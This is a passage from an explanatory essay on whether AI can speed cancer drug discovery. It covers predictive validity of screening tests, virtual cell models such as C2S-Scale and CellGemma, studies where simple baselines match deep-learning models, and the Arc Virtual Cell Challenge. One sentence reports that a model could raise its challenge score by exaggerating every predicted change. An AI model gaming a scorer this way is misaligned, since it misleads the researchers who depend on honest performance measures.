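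Shaywitz says AI does well when there are enough relevant observations, a clear goal, and feedback that is quick, cheap and reliable. Formal proof offers all of these. Protein structure prediction offered nearly all of them, as decades of experiments had supplied the right answers. Choosing a target for a cancer drug offers hardly any. The goal is for a patient to live longer, the feedback takes years, and results from one type of cell may not hold in another, or even in the same type in a different laboratory.

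Vertex's failure to get a working drug from about 50 AI firms fits this picture but is weaker evidence than it seems. Every firm searched the same data, so the attempts weren't independent. If they had been, we could be fairly confident that such a firm has less than a 6 percent chance of success. Vertex's Jeff Leiden also didn't say when the firms tried or what models they used. He said more carefully that AI "just doesn't work by itself", and he finds it useful as an assistant to scientists.

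Other companies use AI this way for decisions closer to the patient. Bayer's gene therapy unit had AI search 100 million patient records for the diseases best suited to its gene-editing technology, and got a list of five within days. A good list could matter more than designing a molecule faster, because the choice of disease affects every later trial, but it will take years to learn whether this one is good.

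### Today's trials test yesterday's tools

The drugs now giving results began with tools that are very old by AI standards. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, and Insilico chose rentosertib's target even earlier. Neither company used anything like today's reasoning models. A poor phase 2 record for drugs from those years is therefore weak evidence about Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which can read far more of the literature and reason about it for days.

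Nor can we assume that newer models will do better. A model that outscores virologists on virology questions has shown that it knows what virologists know, but picking the right target for a cancer drug often requires knowledge that nobody has yet. The best models might be much better at spotting targets that existing evidence already rules out, and that alone could raise the success rate in phase 2. Or the evidence might be too thin for anyone to tell. The trials so far are consistent with either possibility.

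Always blaming disappointing results on old tools is also risky, because the tools used to start a trial will be old by the time it ends. Laboratory tests of AI-generated ideas can give an answer sooner, and AI companies are becoming better able to run them. Anthropic bought two biotech companies in 2026, including a one-person company run almost entirely by AI, and OpenAI bought an AI drug-discovery firm in October.

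Results in patients will take longer. Rentosertib took nearly six years to get from the search for a target to published phase 2a results. If a current model picked a new cancer target in 2026 and development went at the same speed, we would learn around 2032 whether the drug seemed to help patients.

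## Would accurate computer models of cells and patients change the answer?

If a computer could accurately predict what a drug does in a person, a company wouldn't have to wait until 2032 to learn whether a target it picked in 2026 was a good one. Medicine would then have a quick, cheap way to reject ideas that don't work, closer to what Lean does for mathematical proofs. Computers can already score millions of drug candidates, but the scores are useful only if they match what later happens in patients.

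### A better test or more candidates?

Eroom's law, the long rise in the cost of developing a drug, is puzzling because researchers' tools improved greatly over the same period. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) suggests an explanation. Most of the new tools let companies test more candidates, but the tests may have become worse at picking the right ones.

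They call a test's ability to pick good candidates its predictive validity, meaning how closely its ranking of candidates matches their ranking on a later, more definitive measure, such as success in patients. They express it as a correlation, r, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. A test can be reliable without being valid. If a drug shrinks tumours in mice every time but never in people, repeating the mouse experiment won't reveal the problem.

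A simple calculation shows how much r matters. Suppose the candidates' true quality and their test scores both follow a bell curve, with correlation r between them. If you test N candidates and pick the one with the highest score, its expected true quality is

$$r \times M_N$$

standard deviations above the average candidate. Here $M_N$ is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 3.24 for 1,000 draws and 3.85 for 10,000.

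| Predictive validity (r) | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.47 | 4.38 |

When r is 0.4, testing 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the expected quality of the winner from 1.30 to 1.54. Raising r to 0.5 and testing just 1,000 gives 1.62. The company would have to test about 22,000 candidates to do as well with r at 0.4. When r is 0.9, the winner from 1,000 candidates has a higher expected quality than the winner from a million with r at 0.5.

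The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent draws from one population and that the correlation is as strong among the highest scores as elsewhere. The second assumption is doubtful if an AI designs molecules to score well, since some will do so only because of flaws in the test. Using a single number for quality is also a simplification, because real drugs have to be both safe and effective. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often got similar results.

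Their own model calculates something slightly different, the share of candidates passing a test that would go on to succeed. They find that when good candidates are rare, raising r by 0.1 can make up for testing only a tenth or even a hundredth as many. This is because bad candidates that pass a mediocre test can easily outnumber the few good ones. If r is very low, testing more candidates hardly helps.

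Adding more mediocre tests isn't a good substitute either. Suppose one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test at 0.9, a company screens about 14 candidates for every good one it finds. With three tests in a row, each at 0.6 and equally correlated with one another, it screens about 70. A second test can make the choices worse if its results mostly match the first test's and it poorly predicts results in patients.

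Scannell and Bosley also hypothesize that tests got worse because companies stopped using the good ones. A test with high predictive validity tends to produce good drugs, and once a disease has good drugs, companies lose interest in both the disease and the test. That leaves them working on diseases without good tests. If that's right, the cancers that remain hard to treat are also the ones where laboratory results are least predictive of results in patients.

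It is also hard to know whether a new test is better. If you estimate r from n drugs whose results in patients you already know, the typical error is about $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n}$. With 30 drugs and a true r of 0.4, the error is about 0.15, so you couldn't tell 0.4 from 0.5. Getting it down to 0.05 takes about 280 drugs. So a computer model could be good enough to make a big difference before anyone could show that it was.

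### What a perfect model of a cell would add

A virtual cell is a computer model that predicts how a cell responds to a drug or a genetic change. Most current ones predict gene activity, meaning how much RNA the cell makes from each gene. Researchers check these predictions against experiments on cells in a dish, which are an imperfect guide to how patients will respond.

Suppose the dish experiment has a correlation of 0.4 with results in patients, and the virtual cell has a correlation of 0.9 with the dish. If everything the model knows about patients comes through the dish, its correlation with patients is

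$$0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$$

and even a perfect virtual cell can't get above 0.4. It could still be very useful, because it is so much cheaper to run. The best of a million simulated candidates at 0.36 has an expected quality of 1.75, compared with 1.30 for the best of 1,000 in the laboratory. But that gain comes entirely from testing more candidates, which the table shows to be an expensive way to improve.

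A virtual cell could raise r itself if it predicted what happens in cells that laboratories can't easily test. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) gives as examples rare cell types, diseased cells that don't survive well in a dish, and tissue that behaves normally only inside the body. Tumours are a good example too, since cancer cells that have adapted to a dish may respond differently from those in a patient. To make these predictions, a model must be able to apply what it learned from one kind of cell to another.

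A model of a whole patient would need far more, including how the liver breaks a drug down and how the immune system reacts. Some of these parts already exist. Inductive (2026), a company that predicts the properties of drug molecules, beat more than 270 entrants in a blind contest to predict how strongly each of 750 compounds blocks four of the enzymes that clear most drugs from the body. Blocking these enzymes can make other medicines dangerous. Learning to predict whether a drug will help a cancer patient live longer is much harder, because each data point requires a completed drug trial.

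### Do bigger models predict cells better?

C2S-Scale, which Google and Yale released in October 2025, is probably the closest thing in biology to janus's simulator, because it is a language model that reads and generates descriptions of cells. The researchers turn each cell into a "cell sentence", a list of its genes in order of activity, and train the model to predict these sentences along with scientific text. Its versions range from 410 million to 27 billion parameters and were trained on more than 50 million human and mouse cells, according to Helical's *Model Card for Cell2Sen (C2S-Scale)*. The summary *cell2sentence scale 27b* reports that performance improved smoothly with size on tasks such as identifying a cell's type or tissue of origin.

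The researchers also gave the largest model a task harder than naming known cell types and closer to finding a treatment. Many tumours escape the immune system because their cells display too few protein fragments on their surface for immune cells to recognise. The model had to find a drug that increases this display only when a little interferon, an immune signal, is already present. It simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs in patient samples with that signal and in isolated cells without it.

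Its most striking prediction was that silmitasertib would have this effect, which nobody had reported before. Laboratory tests on a type of human cell absent from the model's training data matched the prediction. Silmitasertib alone had no effect and a low dose of interferon had a small one, but together they raised the display by about 50 percent. Azizi and Perozzi (2025), in *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*, say the smaller models couldn't solve this task, as we'd expect if better simulators matter most for the hardest problems.

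This is good evidence that such a model can produce a new and correct hypothesis about cancer cells. It is weaker evidence of how often the model does so, because the announcement describes one success without saying how many of the other predictions failed. The test also measured a change in cells in a dish, not in patients.

Google DeepMind's *CellGemma*, from 2026, is one-sixth as large as Google's earlier 27-billion-parameter model but learned from more than 564 million cell states. It also gets extra information, such as a drug's molecular structure and the network of proteins around a gene. It predicts only how a cell's response differs from the average response, rather than the cell's whole state. Google says CellGemma was the only model in the company's study to beat a simple average on all 32 evaluations. It didn't need to be bigger to do this, but the data, inputs and training task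 all changed at once, so we can't tell which of them helped.

Some of CellGemma's predictions also held up in the laboratory. Some thyroid cancer cells carry too little of GPNMB, a surface marker that CAR-T cells can target. The model screened nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs for ways to increase it. Several of the drugs it ranked highly raised GPNMB levels, and in a dish, CAR-T cells then wiped out tumour cells that they couldn't clear without the drugs. A treatment would still have to avoid raising the marker on healthy cells.

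Size has been an even poorer guide to accuracy with protein language models, which learn from proteins' amino acid sequences. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) compared how well more than 600 models predict what happens when researchers switch off a gene. Three protein models with 16 billion parameters each ranked below a cell model with 3 million. A protein's sequence contains little information about which other genes will respond when the protein disappears. Size did help among cell models of the same family, where the one with 100 million parameters beat those with 10 million and 3 million.

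The ten best sources of information in that comparison all drew on what biologists had already worked out, such as which proteins interact and what each gene does. Some were written descriptions of genes that a language model had turned into numbers. On one leukaemia cell line, the best source closed 77 percent of the gap between a crude average and the accuracy of a repeated experiment. The prediction method was also very simple, averaging the results for the most similar genes that researchers had already switched off.

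### Embarrassingly simple competitors

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, five of which had already learned from large collections of cells. The data came from experiments that increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the remaining 62 pairs.

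Their simplest competitor just adds the two separate effects together. If $y_0$ is normal gene activity, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the activity after turning up genes A and B separately, it predicts

$$\hat y_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

for both at once. All seven models did worse than this. The formula can't predict any case in which two genes have a surprising joint effect, but the models couldn't find those cases either, and did no better than a baseline that always predicts no change.

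The tests also covered genes that were never switched off in the training data, and none of the models consistently beat the average of that data. One of the models, UCE, did equally well with 4 layers and with 33. Learning from large atlases of undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit over random numbers. Learning from experiments that switched off genes in a different cell line helped consistently. An atlas shows which genes tend to be active together, but finding out which of them affects the others takes an intervention.

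Other groups found much the same. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025), Wong, Hill and Moccia of Pfizer beat the best deep-learning methods with a simple baseline. *Systema* found that plain averages did about as well as established methods on ten datasets. Cole and colleagues saw little advantage for large models on the gene-pair data, but they saw clear differences between models on a larger dataset, with about 2,000 genes switched off in each of four cell lines. Some of the disappointing results may therefore come from tests too small to distinguish good models from bad ones. For drugs, though, they found that no model convincingly beat the crude baselines at predicting the size of the changes. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that the question is still open.

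### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, runs a yearly contest that avoids some of these problems by keeping the answers secret. In 2025, teams predicted the effects of turning down genes in human embryonic stem cells, after seeing some examples from the same cells. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* says the models didn't consistently beat naive baselines across all the measures, and that the winning teams combined deep learning with ordinary statistics. The company Turbine came 15th out of 337 teams with a simple linear model.

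One participating team also showed that a model could raise its score on one of the three measures by exaggerating every change it predicted. As with any imperfect verifier, a model can score higher without predicting the biology more accurately.

The 2026 contest was harder and closer to what medicine needs. Teams had to predict how turning down 300 genes would affect three unfamiliar cell lines, and saw those cells only in their undisturbed state. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and the next five teams were all within 0.02 of that score.

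The top teams whose methods are known started with data from lab experiments on the same genes in other cells. For 298 of the 300 genes, such data already existed in two other human cell lines. Only one team in the top three, from the company Xaira, built its method around a large pre-trained model. It combined the model's predictions with data from earlier experiments and applied a statistical correction.

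Arc's analysis shows that the models have learned what cells have in common but still miss much of what makes each type different. When researchers turned down the same gene in different cell lines, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the ten best models in the validation round predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. A typical real experiment changed the activity of 22 to 44 genes significantly, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. The models also scored clearly lower on a brain cancer line, where turning down a gene typically affected 102 other genes, than on the other two lines. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said current models don't add much beyond looking up the measurement in another cell line.

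A model that mostly repeats the average response can be right about most genes and still be little use for cancer. A cancer treatment has to harm tumour cells and spare healthy ones, so a useful model has to predict how their responses differ, which is what these models predict worst.

### Too little data or too little capability?

Many people in the field blame a lack of data. Arc Institute, in an announcement of new funding, says "the biggest barrier to an accurate virtual cell is data", and plans more than a billion cell experiments. Illumina credits its win to a new algorithm and to its Billion Cell Atlas, which records the effects of genetic changes in more than 200 cell lines. Inductive's co-founder Ben Birnbaum says "data is the bottleneck" in chemistry compared with coding and mathematics. All three organisations collect data and two of them sell products based on it, which gives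 them some incentive to hold this view. But Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found a benefit from intervention data, which also suggests that a lack of data is a problem.

The quality of the data may matter as much as the amount. Cellular Intelligence, a company developing models of cell signalling, describes a study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels. Many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell, which the study found limits what a model can learn. The errors typical of modern sequencing had little effect on protein sequence models, so noise doesn't explain why large protein models did so badly at predicting responses to switched-off genes.

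FlowState's result is the best evidence on the other side. The team used only public data, from 222 datasets in 128 studies covering 86 kinds of cell environment, so every other team could have done the same. Much of the work was making the results comparable, because different laboratories measure cells differently and sometimes even name genes differently. This suggests that existing data contain information that most people haven't managed to use. A more capable AI could help with that even without a new experiment.

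Separating the two explanations would require changing one thing at a time. Researchers who study how language models improve often describe a model's error with a formula like

$$\text{error} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of data, and E is the error that would remain however large both became. Suppose a virtual cell has an error of 0.50, made up of 0.20 from E, 0.05 from the model's size and 0.25 from the amount of data. If making either N or D ten times larger halves its term, a larger model lowers the error only to 0.475, while more data lowers it to 0.375. Someone who trained models of several sizes on several amounts of data could estimate all three parts. Repeating the laboratory measurements would show how much of E is just noise.

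The test has to use cell lines for which no model was trained on disturbed cells. Otherwise, models could score well by learning what cells have in common. The test also has to vary the kind of training data, not just the amount, because a hundred million more undisturbed cells might improve a model less than ten thousand with a gene switched off.

Size isn't the same as capability, though. A cell model with ten times as many parameters still can't detect that two laboratories used different names for the same gene. Researchers could test this ability by giving an older and a newer general-purpose AI the same public datasets and computing budget, and asking each to build the best predictor it can. If the newer AI's predictor did much better in unfamiliar cells, capability was holding the field back. If both predictors did about equally badly, and both improved once the AIs got measurements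 from similar cells, the problem was missing facts. I suspect capability and missing facts both matter, with capability helping most with the messy data people already have, and new measurements helping most with the differences between cells.

### Choosing what to measure

Sceptics think even a very capable AI would still need measurements. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that a realistic simulation first requires real-world data, and one reader who agrees comments that such data don't exist for most future AI systems. Another problem, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top*, is that RNA is only a fingerprint of a cell's internal state, so a model could predict RNA perfectly and still not predict what a drug company cares about, such as whether the cell dies.

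I think the sceptics are right that a simulation can only contain facts that someone has measured or that follow from known ones. A cell has far too many atoms for a computer to calculate its behaviour from the laws of physics in practice, though it could in principle. A more optimistic reader on Understanding AI accepts that even a superintelligence would need outside data, and disagrees mainly about how much better its simulations would be than ours.

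The better reply is that AI can choose which measurements to make. An experiment is most informative when you can't predict its result. If the chance of a positive result is p, the expected information in bits is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit when p is 50 percent and only 0.08 when p is 99 percent. One well-chosen experiment can therefore be worth about twelve whose results were nearly certain. A virtual cell that is often wrong could still be good at this if it knows where it is likely to be wrong. For example, it could tell researchers to test the cell lines where its predictions are least certain, instead of measuring another line much like those they already have.

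In the earlier example, only one of twenty equally promising compounds works. If a laboratory can test a mixture of ten compounds at once, each test rules out about half of those that remain. Choosing tests this efficiently lets the laboratory find the right compound in five tests without knowing in advance which one it is. Real compounds can interfere with one another in a mixture, so it wouldn't always work this well.

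Choosing well doesn't make an experiment faster, and it can make the whole search slower. The five tests have to run one after another because each depends on the last, while a laboratory with enough equipment could test all twenty compounds at the same time. The delay is small if a test takes a day, but if it takes a year, testing everything at once saves four years.

For the slowest measurements, an AI could start with drugs whose effects in people are already known. Companies have tested thousands of drugs in human trials, including many that failed. Trying a few hundred of these drugs in a new laboratory test or virtual cell would show how well that test or model predicts results in patients, without treating anyone new. The AI could help choose the drugs that best distinguish a good test from a bad one, but companies would first have to share the compounds and the results of their failed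 trials.
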